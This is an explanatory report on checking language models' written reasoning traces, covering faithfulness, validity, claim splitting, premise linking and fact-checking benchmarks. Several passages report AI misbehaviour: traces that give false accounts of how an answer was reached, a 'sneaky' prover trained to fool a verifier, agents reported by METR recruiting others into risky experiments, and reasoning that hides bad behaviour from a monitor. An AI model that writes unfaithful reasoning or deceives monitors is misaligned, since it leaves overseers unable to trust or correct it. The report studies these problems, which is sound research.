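# Checking a language model's reasoning: facts, inferences and what the written chain of thought can show

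## What a written chain of reasoning is and what can be asked of it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. A model asked whether 91 is prime, for example, may write that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it and that 7 times 13 is 91, before it answers "no". People read a trace to check the answer and to learn how the model arrived at it. These purposes call for different evidence. The lines about 91 prove that it is not prime, but they don't show how the model got the answer, which it may have recalled from memory.

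### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible piece of text is to come next. These pieces, called tokens, include short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms one layer after another. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed within it are the model's activations. The pass ends with a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating a hundred-token paragraph therefore takes about a hundred forward passes.

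A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in a single pass, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws on complexity theory to argue that one pass cannot in general carry out a search, because searching requires looking at an intermediate result, using it to choose the next move and deciding when to stop. The model can get around this limit by writing down a partial result, since the next pass starts from text that contains it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, in an idealised setting, a model with room for a given number of written steps can imitate any computation of that many steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer.

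So a trace can help a model reach its answer, though a particular trace may not. If a question is easy enough to answer in one forward pass, the model may compute the answer in that pass and still write out a paragraph of reasoning.

Writing out the steps began, in 2022, as a way of phrasing the request: researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" improved the answers. Developers then built the habit into training. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a trace, often a very long one, before it answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, describe the usual method, which is reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn a reward. In the published recipes for two well-known reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi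 K1.5, the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. Such training favours traces that help the model reach right answers. It puts no direct pressure on them to be correct derivations, or to be accurate accounts of anything. (Process reward models, which score each step, would add some of that pressure, but these recipes do without them.)

Many reasoning models put the trace between a pair of tags so that software can separate it from the answer, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. Customers often see a summary instead of this trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page for this feature of its Claude models, a different model writes the summary. No setting returns the raw trace, and recent models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under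 which OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Google also offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". The raw text is available for some models with published weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosting services should return it.

A summary of a chain of reasoning can leave out a false claim or hide a gap between two steps, so a reader who checks only the summary can miss errors in the original.

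### Five properties and one small question

A good trace for the question "Was Marie Curie alive when the Eiffel Tower opened?" might read: *Marie Curie was born in 1867. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. She died in 1934. The year 1889 lies between 1867 and 1934, so she was alive.*

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the trace, and this one is easy to follow. *Factuality* is whether its claims are true. A claim is a statement about the world that someone can check on its own; the claims here are three dates, each of which can be checked in an encyclopedia. *Validity* concerns the steps, which are the moves from earlier statements to a new one. A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it relies on are all true. *Soundness* is validity plus true premises, which together guarantee a true conclusion. *Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects what actually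 led the model to its answer.

Suppose the trace gives the opening year as 1899. The claim is false, but 1899 also lies between 1867 and 1934, so the step is still valid and the answer is still right, though only by luck. If the trace had given 1939, an equally valid step would have led to a wrong answer.

Or suppose it leaves out her death and concludes that she was alive when the tower opened in 1889 because she was born in 1867. Both dates and the conclusion are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the dates. By the same argument, Mozart, born in 1756, would also have been alive when the tower opened.

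A third change is to the prompt, not the trace. The person asking adds, "My history teacher says she was." Suppose the model says yes because of this remark, and would have said yes whatever the dates were, but still writes the good trace word for word. Everything in the trace is true and the step is valid, but the trace is a false account of how the model reached its answer.

The table also includes a version in private shorthand ("MC 67–34, ET 89, in, Y"). For every row except the one with the teacher, we assume that the model actually got its answer from what it wrote.

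| Trace | Legible | Claims true | Step valid | Sound | Faithful | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opening year given as 1899 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Death left out | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full trace, answer fixed by the teacher's remark | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shorthand | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

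The last column, which benchmarks normally report, is the same in every row. The first and fourth rows contain identical text, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Evidence about faithfulness therefore has to come from the model's activations or from experiments such as hint tests, in which researchers plant a cue and check whether the trace mentions it.

### The same properties under other names

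Researchers don't use these words consistently. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the criteria that researchers apply to traces and sorts them into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

A step is grounded if it is true according to the query, which includes the question and any documents supplied with it. Groundedness is close to factuality but not the same. If a supplied document gave 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, a step repeating that year would be grounded but false. Some evaluators combine the two. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a single factuality mark from 1 to 5, for which every step must be both factually correct and grounded in the problem.

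The survey uses "validity" for several standards. Some researchers require that earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new step not contradict them. The Curie trace with her death left out fails the first test but passes the second, so a report that "90% of steps were valid" means little unless the reader knows which test the researchers applied. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from groundedness using the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

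A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 42 comes from. A trace can skip a step and stay valid if the missing step can be deduced from what is already there. Curie's death can't be deduced from her birth and the opening of a tower, so leaving it out does more harm. Lee and Hockenmaier concede that coherence is partly subjective. In their example, two groups of annotators disagreed over whether a trivial statement about parts and wholes was necessary.

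Finally, utility is whether a step helps the model reach the right answer. A false statement doesn't necessarily reduce utility. For example, the incorrect year 1899 doesn't count against the Curie trace on this criterion.

Faithfulness isn't among the four, and the word has two meanings in the literature. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the more common one is consistency with the query and the earlier steps, which amounts to groundedness plus validity. The other, used throughout this report, is accuracy about the model's internal reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier suggest that if a trace is unfaithful in this second sense, the earlier steps won't support its final step, which would make unfaithfulness a kind of incoherence. The trace with the teacher's remark is a counterexample, because its earlier steps fully support its final step but the answer didn't come from them.

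Nwadike and colleagues keep the two apart. A trace is faithful, in their usage, when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. It is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Their "valid" is wider than the logician's, since a false date would count against it. They also propose a way to score each property. For validity, let *v* be 1 if a step passes the checker and 0 if it fails, and let trace *j* of *N* have *T<sub>j</sub>* steps:

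- step validity rate = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (1/*T<sub>j</sub>*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *v<sub>j,t</sub>*
- verified solution rate = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Π<sub>*t*</sub> *v<sub>j,t</sub>*

The step validity rate averages the pass-or-fail scores of the steps within each trace, then averages across traces. The verified solution rate multiplies the scores within each trace instead, so one failed step brings the whole trace to zero. A long trace with one failed step can therefore score high on step validity without proving its conclusion. If the Curie trace is counted as four steps (three dates and a comparison), the version with 1899 scores 0.75 for step validity and 0 for verified solution.

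To test faithfulness, they propose changing a step in the trace that ought to matter, checking whether the answer changes as it should, and reporting the share of changes that have the expected effect. If someone alters 1934 to 1884 in the Curie trace and has the model continue from there, a model that works from the dates should now answer no, while the model that took its answer from the teacher will still answer yes.

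### How often right answers rest on bad steps

Mismatches like those in the table are common in practice. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. That figure describes models of that year and depends on judgements about steps written in ordinary language.

Puduppully and colleagues removed the need for judgement by working with artificial problems. The iGSM generator produces school-style word problems, such as how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have, and records all the dependencies between quantities. A program can then test every step of a trace, checking that each quantity was defined earlier, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right and that the trace ends at the quantity to be found. The researchers trained small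 models, with 124 million parameters, on perfect traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and then gave them longer problems.

On problems of familiar length, right answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. At 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities. In one illustration, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still gets the right number, and a reader who only rechecked the arithmetic would miss the error.

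Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces taken from other problems. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length. Most of the problems they solved were short, and on the longest ones their accuracy fell to about what a model would score by always answering zero. This fits the earlier point about forward passes, that easy questions may not need the trace. The percentages may not carry over to large commercial models, since these models were tiny and the problems synthetic. Puduppully and colleagues also say that they measured validity, not faithfulness, so a model that writes an invalid trace may still have computed something sensible internally.

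### Justification and discovery

Philosophers of science have long distinguished showing that a conclusion is right from showing how someone came to it. Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, called these the context of justification and the context of discovery. He wrote that actual thinking consists of "vague and fluctuating processes" that seldom follow logic and may skip whole groups of operations. Psychology studies these processes, while the theory of knowledge studies a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable operations that replaces the real links between the start and end of a line of thought. His example was the difference between how mathematicians find a theorem and how they present it in public.

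Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, quotes Sturm and Gigerenzer's distinction between asking how someone came to accept a claim and asking whether the claim is justified. For example, Einstein's biography bears on how he came to accept relativity, but whether the theory is justified depends on the arguments for it.

After Thomas Kuhn's work on the history of science, some scholars rejected the distinction because they thought a scientific argument can't be judged apart from the history in which it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* records a long dispute over where to draw the distinction and what it is useful for. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach's own version was less clear-cut than is usually thought, because his reconstruction had to correspond to the scientist's actual thinking and could retain the scientist's logical mistakes.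 Most of this dispute is about what philosophers of science should study, so the two questions are still enough for reading traces.

A trace is hard to classify as either discovery or justification. A mathematician writes up a proof after finding it, but a model writes its trace before the answer and computes each later token from text that includes the trace. The trace may therefore be part of how the model finds the answer, or it may be a plausible derivation of an answer that something else had already determined.

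A reader who wants only the answer, and can check every premise and step, doesn't need the chain of thought to be faithful. A sound argument establishes its conclusion whoever produced it and however they reached it. The full Curie trace shows that she was alive in 1889, and learning about the teacher's remark doesn't change that.

Whether a model works from dates or follows the teacher matters for predicting what it will do next time. If a user asks whether Marie Curie was alive when the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and adds that the teacher says she was, a model that works from dates will answer no, but one that follows the teacher will answer yes and may well produce a trace that supports that answer. A reader could not have predicted this from the sound trace about the Eiffel Tower.

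What drove the model's reasoning also matters when the checks are incomplete, as they usually are outside mathematics. For example, a doctor reading a trace that recommends a diagnosis can confirm the test results it cites and agree that they support the diagnosis. But the argument isn't a proof, and its strength depends on what it left out. If a remark in the prompt had determined the diagnosis, the trace might cite only the findings that fit, all of them true. Checking each claim wouldn't reveal that selection, but knowing what drove the choice of evidence would.

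Other readers want to learn about a model's behaviour and have no argument to check. According to Puduppully and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, went through the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents in 2026 and reported that agents had coordinated and had recruited others into risky experiments. One trace included a passage about possibly giving up the agent's own success for the good of the group. A reader wants to know whether that passage had anything to do with what the agent did, not whether it is sound. As Puduppully and colleagues observe, the fact that a trace helps the model reach right answers doesn't establish this connection.

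## Splitting the written reasoning into claims and steps

To check a trace, a reader has to pick out a particular statement, work out what would make it true or which earlier lines it depends on, and then look at that evidence or those lines. Someone who reads from top to bottom and notices nothing wrong has skipped most of this. The Curie trace that omits her death reads smoothly and ends on the right answer, so a reader has little reason to ask what is missing.

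### What readers catch and miss

Training can make traces harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It got more problems right, but it began solving each one in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Seventy-five paid judges, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper, made 15,983 judgements. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on those it wrote before this training. The drop was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to notice errors.

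Kirchner and colleagues then trained for legibility through a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, and repeated the cycle.

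Over successive rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions. By the end they did as well as they had on the model's original solutions, and the model solved considerably more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. These results all come from easy problems and hurried judges. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to spot, but the ten judges in that pilot saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

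Later studies examined how seeing a model's reasoning affects people's decisions to accept its answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 60.9% of the right ones, while those who also saw the raw reasoning trace accepted 76.0%. The published accuracy figures imply that participants accepted about 53% of wrong answers without the trace and 55% with it, so the trace didn't help them reject wrong answers. The abstract concludes that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but nearly all the increase in these figures is on right answers.

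An explanation that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%, but readers also accepted fewer right answers (67.7%) than with the trace. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could be chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning beside an AI's suggestions made people more likely to make mistakes when the suggestion was wrong.

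Readers notice some types of error more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one model-written explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step. They also flagged 15.5% of the error-free explanations, so some of the 39.4% were probably lucky guesses. Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six vision-language models. Models given the same detection task missed omissions more often than other errors.

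Readers find more errors in reasoning when someone has already divided it into parts. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people maths solutions with planted errors and asked them to find the faulty step. With plain text, participants found 73.5% of the errors. This rose to 80.6% with an interface that showed one step at a time, with matching colours for matching quantities, and to 85.6% with a diagram of linked steps. The interfaces combined several aids, so the improvement can't be attributed to the links alone. Nine in ten solutions in the pool were wrong, which gave participants more reason to search for errors than they would normally have.

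Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that added reasoning text can also lead a model reviewer to miss faults.

### Finding the claims

Suppose someone asks how many years passed between the first crewed Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, and a model writes:

*The question is about the landing and the Wall. I'll find both years and subtract. The landing was in 1969. The Wall fell in 1991, I think. So that's 22 years. Wait, 1991 was when the Soviet Union broke up. It fell in 1989. So the answer is 20 years.*

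The answer is right. A finished split of the trace looks like this:

| Line | Text | Kind | Claim that stands alone | Relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question is about the landing and the Wall. | restatement | – | – | – |
| 2 | I'll find both years and subtract. | plan | – | – | – |
| 3 | The landing was in 1969. | fact | The first crewed Moon landing took place in 1969. | – | stands |
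| 4 | The Wall fell in 1991, I think. | guess | The Berlin Wall fell in 1991. | – | withdrawn at line 7 |
| 5 | So that's 22 years. | inference | The first crewed Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall were 22 years apart. | 3, 4 | withdrawn with line 4 |
| 6 | Wait, 1991 was when the Soviet Union broke up. | fact | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. | – | stands |
| 7 | It fell in 1989. | fact | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | – | stands |
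| 8 | So the answer is 20 years. | inference | The first crewed Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall were 20 years apart. | 3, 7 | stands |

The table splits the text at the end of each sentence. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) does the same in ReasonDiag, a program that looks for errors in traces and displays them. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) instead splits at words that often mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "So" and "Wait". That method would divide the text in the table into four units: lines 1 to 4, line 5, lines 6 and 7, and line 8. Longer units keep related sentences together, but the first unit here contains both a true date and a false one, so a single verdict can't be right about both.

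Splitting the reasoning too finely also causes problems. Someone could split line 6 into three claims: the Soviet Union existed, it broke up, and this happened in 1991. The first two are hardly worth checking, and enough claims like them would make a bad trace look accurate, since one false date among ten claims is a lower error rate than one among four. Splitting conditional statements does more harm. "If the Wall fell in 1991, the gap is 22 years" is true, but a splitter that separates its halves produces two false claims.

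The next step is to set aside sentences that make no claim. ReasonDiag uses a language model to give each sentence one of eight roles, including plan, recalled fact, calculation and expression of uncertainty, and to decide separately whether it contains anything checkable. In a test set of 13 traces, 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences contained something checkable. The rest were sentences like "Let us consider this approach", which can't be false even if the approach is a bad one.

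Guesses are harder to sort. Line 4, for example, expresses doubt but also gives a date, so the table lists the date as a claim and marks it as a guess. Dropping "I think" would hide the model's doubt, and dropping the whole sentence would leave the date unchecked even though line 5 uses it. Chen and colleagues describe a trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model first gave some statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then repeated them as established facts without any new evidence. Linking the later sentences to the original guess keeps the repetitions from looking like independent support.

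Each remaining claim then has to make sense without its neighbours. In line 3 the model writes only "the landing". If the splitter rewrites this as "the first Moon landing", without "crewed", a fact-checker could reject 1969 because the Soviet probe Luna 9 landed in 1966. In line 7 the model corrects an error, but the nearest noun before "It" is the Soviet Union, so a careless splitter could introduce a new error by writing "The Soviet Union fell in 1989".

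### Linking each step to its premises

An inference can't be judged until the verifier knows what it rests on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step *s<sub>i</sub>* as a set *P<sub>i</sub>* of earlier steps. Let *F* be 1 if someone can verify the step from the statements given, and 0 otherwise. The set must then satisfy two conditions:

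- *F*(*s<sub>i</sub>* | *P<sub>i</sub>*) = 1, so the premises are enough;
- *F*(*s<sub>i</sub>* | *P<sub>i</sub>* without *s<sub>j</sub>*) = 0 for every *s<sub>j</sub>* in *P<sub>i</sub>*, so none of them is spare.

The premises of line 8 are lines 3 and 7, because verifying the 20 years requires both. A line can have more than one possible set of premises. If the model had stated the 1989 date twice, either statement could be the source for line 8.

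Mukherjee and colleagues find a step's premises by giving a language model the question, all the earlier steps and the new step, and asking which earlier steps the new one uses. They also tried asking about one pair of steps at a time, but a trace of 30 steps then needs 435 questions instead of about 30, and the models tended to add steps that the new one used only indirectly. With one question per step, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the true premises on four sets of maths problems, though about 30% of the premises it listed for the competition problems in MATH were unnecessary.

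Mukherjee and colleagues consider a missing premise worse than an extra one. If the link from line 8 to line 3 is missing, the verifier is given only the fact that the Wall fell in 1989, so it cannot confirm the 20 years. Even a linker that finds 95% of premises will miss about three in a long trace that has sixty.

Links also show whether an error was made in a step or inherited. Mukherjee and colleagues call a miscalculation or a faulty inference a native error. An accumulation error is a step that is correct in itself but relies on an incorrect premise. Line 5 is an accumulation error. The step is valid because 1991 minus 1969 is 22, but it is unsound because it relies on an incorrect premise.

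They then tested whether premise links help a model label the steps of a solution. In one condition the model saw the question and the whole solution up to the step. In the other it first identified the premises and then judged the step using only those. These are the percentages of steps that each model labelled correctly in wrong solutions to grade-school problems:

| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
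|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The large gain on accumulation errors came partly from giving some of the task to a program. With the whole solution in view, the model had to recognise inherited errors itself, whereas in the premises condition it only had to find the native errors, and a program followed the links from there. The gain on native errors is better evidence that irrelevant text had been hindering the model, although the prompts differed too. With premises, both models also rejected more correct steps, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse overall on MATH (54.9% against 60.2% without them). The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers checked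 71 samples by hand and disagreed with its premises in 4 and its error labels in 5.

LCoT-GV finds links using a smaller classifier, rather than a large language model, to score whether one piece of text entails or contradicts another. For each new unit, the program selects candidates from earlier in the trace, then links the unit to up to three that support it and up to two that contradict it. A second network learns from the resulting graph to predict whether the final answer is right.

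Jaulmes and Alam trained and tested LCoT-GV on 8,000 traces, half of them with wrong answers. On the two models for which they had comparable results, its average accuracy was 76.6%, against 74.7% for LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that has a language model arrange the trace as a tree. The difference varied widely by subject. LCoT-GV scored 6.6 to 8.7 points higher on programming and 6.5 to 11.3 points higher on graduate-level science questions, but 7.0 to 10.9 points lower on MATH and slightly to moderately lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of many subjects. Jaulmes and Alam attribute the lower scores to language models' difficulty with mathematical inference.

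These scores are weak evidence about whether the links are right. When the researchers replaced the wording of each unit with structural facts, such as how many links it had, accuracy fell to about chance on everything except programming. Removing the contradiction links lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points on average. Most of the signal therefore came from the wording. LCoT-GV also predicts only whether the answer is right, so it can't identify a faulty step, and a bad argument for a right answer counts as a success.

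### When the model changes its mind

Self-correction makes a trace harder to follow. Four of the nine experienced users Chen and colleagues surveyed said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions when a model branched or revised itself. An automatic splitter has to identify which claims the model has retracted. "Wait" is a useful cue, but a model may also write it before checking a claim that turns out to be right. Contradiction is a more reliable cue, but detecting it depends on careful rewriting. Line 7 contradicts line 4 only once "It" is replaced with "The Berlin Wall". Line 6 doesn't contradict line 4, since the Wall and the Soviet Union could both have fallen in 1991.

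Withdrawing line 4 also withdraws line 5, even though the model never explicitly took line 5 back. A program can find such claims by following the links forward from the withdrawn one.

Without this marking, a checker reports a false date and an inherited error among six checkable lines, and the trace gets zero under the strict score described earlier, which allows no failed steps. *Graph of Verification* (2025) describes a method that checks steps in order of dependency and stops at the first error. If the method took these lines in their written order, it would stop at line 4 and never reach the correction. Extra premises also become a problem, because if the linker wrongly adds line 4 to the premises of line 8, the correct answer of 20 years inherits an error that the model had already fixed.

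Deleting withdrawn lines would discard useful evidence. Someone measuring how often a model misremembers dates will want to count line 4. If the model had corrected the date but still answered 22, the link from its answer to the withdrawn claim would be the clearest sign of what went wrong. Benchmarks differ on whether to include corrected errors. DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with marked errors, leaves out errors that the model later corrected, according to Chen and colleagues, who had annotators label its traces again with those errors included.

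On these new labels, ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were errors. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, it found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged were errors. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer errors. ReasonDiag flags a claim if a web search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, and it flags an inference that depends on anything unstated. A strict enough solver could therefore flag line 8 because the premises don't include the rule that the gap between two events is the later year minus the earlier one. The only mention of subtraction is in line 2, which the splitter has already set aside as a plan.

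## Checking the facts stated in the reasoning

Once a trace is split into separate claims, such as "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", a fact-checker can look up each one without rereading the surrounding sentences. A trace can contain a false claim and still end with the right answer, as the Curie trace does with the year 1899. We need experiments to find out how often false claims occur alongside wrong answers, and whether they cause them.

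### From a claim to a score

Suppose someone asks who was president of the United States when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and a model writes:

*Bell was born in Edinburgh. He was at breakfast when he heard that the patent was his. The Patent Office granted it in 1876. Ulysses Grant became president in 1869 and left office in 1881. So it was Grant.*

The checker turns each claim into a search query, collects passages and compares them with the claim. It labels the claim "supported" if the passages back it, "refuted" if they contradict it, and "undecided" if they do neither.

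| Claim | Search query | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell was born in Edinburgh. | Alexander Graham Bell birthplace | biographies that give Edinburgh | supported |
| Bell was at breakfast when he heard that he had the telephone patent. | Bell hears of telephone patent breakfast | pages about the patent, none about breakfast | undecided |
| The US Patent Office granted Bell's telephone patent in 1876. | Bell telephone patent date | the patent, dated 7 March 1876 | supported |
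| Ulysses Grant became US president in 1869. | Ulysses Grant presidency start | a list of presidents that gives 1869 | supported |
| Ulysses Grant left the presidency in 1881. | Ulysses Grant presidency end | a list of presidents that gives 1877 | refuted |

The last sentence of the trace is an inference from the others, so it stays out of the count. The usual score is factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / checked claims = 3/5 = 60%

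Some checkers leave undecided claims out of the total, which would raise this score to 3/4, or 75%. Before comparing two published figures, a reader needs to know whether each one includes undecided claims in the total.

Factual precision weights every claim equally. The wrong year for Grant's departure doesn't affect the answer here, because 1876 falls within his presidency either way. If the trace had given Grant's years correctly but dated the patent to 1878, precision would still be 60%, but a model working from those dates would wrongly answer Rutherford Hayes, who succeeded Grant in 1877.

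### From Wikipedia to web search

This way of scoring became widespread with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had language models write biographies of 183 people, and annotators split the text into "atomic facts", each holding one piece of information, and looked them up in English Wikipedia. For a response *y* with a set *A<sub>y</sub>* of atomic facts and a knowledge source *C*, the score is:

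*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A<sub>y</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*a* in *A<sub>y</sub>*</sub> 1[*a* is supported by *C*]

The bracketed term equals 1 if *C* supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. The definition uses support from a chosen source instead of truth, because sources can disagree. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether *C* supports a given fact, that all facts matter equally and that *C* never contradicts itself.

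The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts. Since human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that finds Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge the facts. It estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out in the overall score, so this low error doesn't show how often a single verdict is right.

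SAFE (2024) searches the open web instead of Wikipedia. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits a long answer into facts, runs searches for each one and judges it from the results. This takes many searches, often for the same evidence. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted about 107 per answer. Their system, also called EAVer, groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when its confidence in a claim is low or medium, and reuses the evidence it finds.

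Zheng and colleagues compared these methods on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers that people had checked. Macro-F1 measures how well a method identifies supported and unsupported claims, weighting the two kinds equally; a perfect score is 100. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and another one.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
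| FActScore, automatic version | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1 of the methods tested, but it accepted more than a third of the claims that people had marked as unsupported. The comparison covers only claims that a program could match to the annotators' list. FActScore's claims matched that list poorly, so its figures are based on fewer claims.

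Models' agreement with people can look much better when the evidence is already provided. In *CAAFC* (2026), three postgraduate volunteers and several language models each chose the stronger of two pieces of evidence and used it to judge a claim. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.946 between the volunteers' majority verdict and the models' unanimous verdict. This comparison leaves out claims that divided the models, which are probably harder.

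Language models used as fact-checkers can also have trouble finding the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They tested six language models as checkers, and the models did worse when the relevant content was in longer or multiple sources and they had to locate it. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question, such as whether an ambulance in Japan is free, than on supplementary claims. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so an overall score mostly reflects accuracy on the easier, supplementary claims.

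### False facts and wrong answers

These tests all concern finished answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) checked the facts inside reasoning traces. Their paper, *Thinking to Recall*, studies why reasoning helps with questions that seem not to need it, such as "Who is the author of this book?" That question has no steps to work through, so a model should either know the answer or not.

They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which fills templates like the one about the book, without access to search. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers with reasoning and 100 without, and calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right.

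Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of *k*. A high pass@100 means that the model usually gives the right answer at least once in 100 attempts, although a user who asks once may not see it. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions needed only one step, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more on the others. The comparison is imprecise because so few questions needed more than one step, but it suggests that breaking questions into parts wasn't the main benefit.

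The researchers then removed the content of the reasoning by replacing each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and had the model answer again. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 20.6% of single attempts right with no reasoning and 26.2% with the repeated phrase. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly answered 2019 both without reasoning and after one copy of the phrase. It correctly answered 2018 after many copies, and also after its own trace, which contained little beyond the question and a plan to search.

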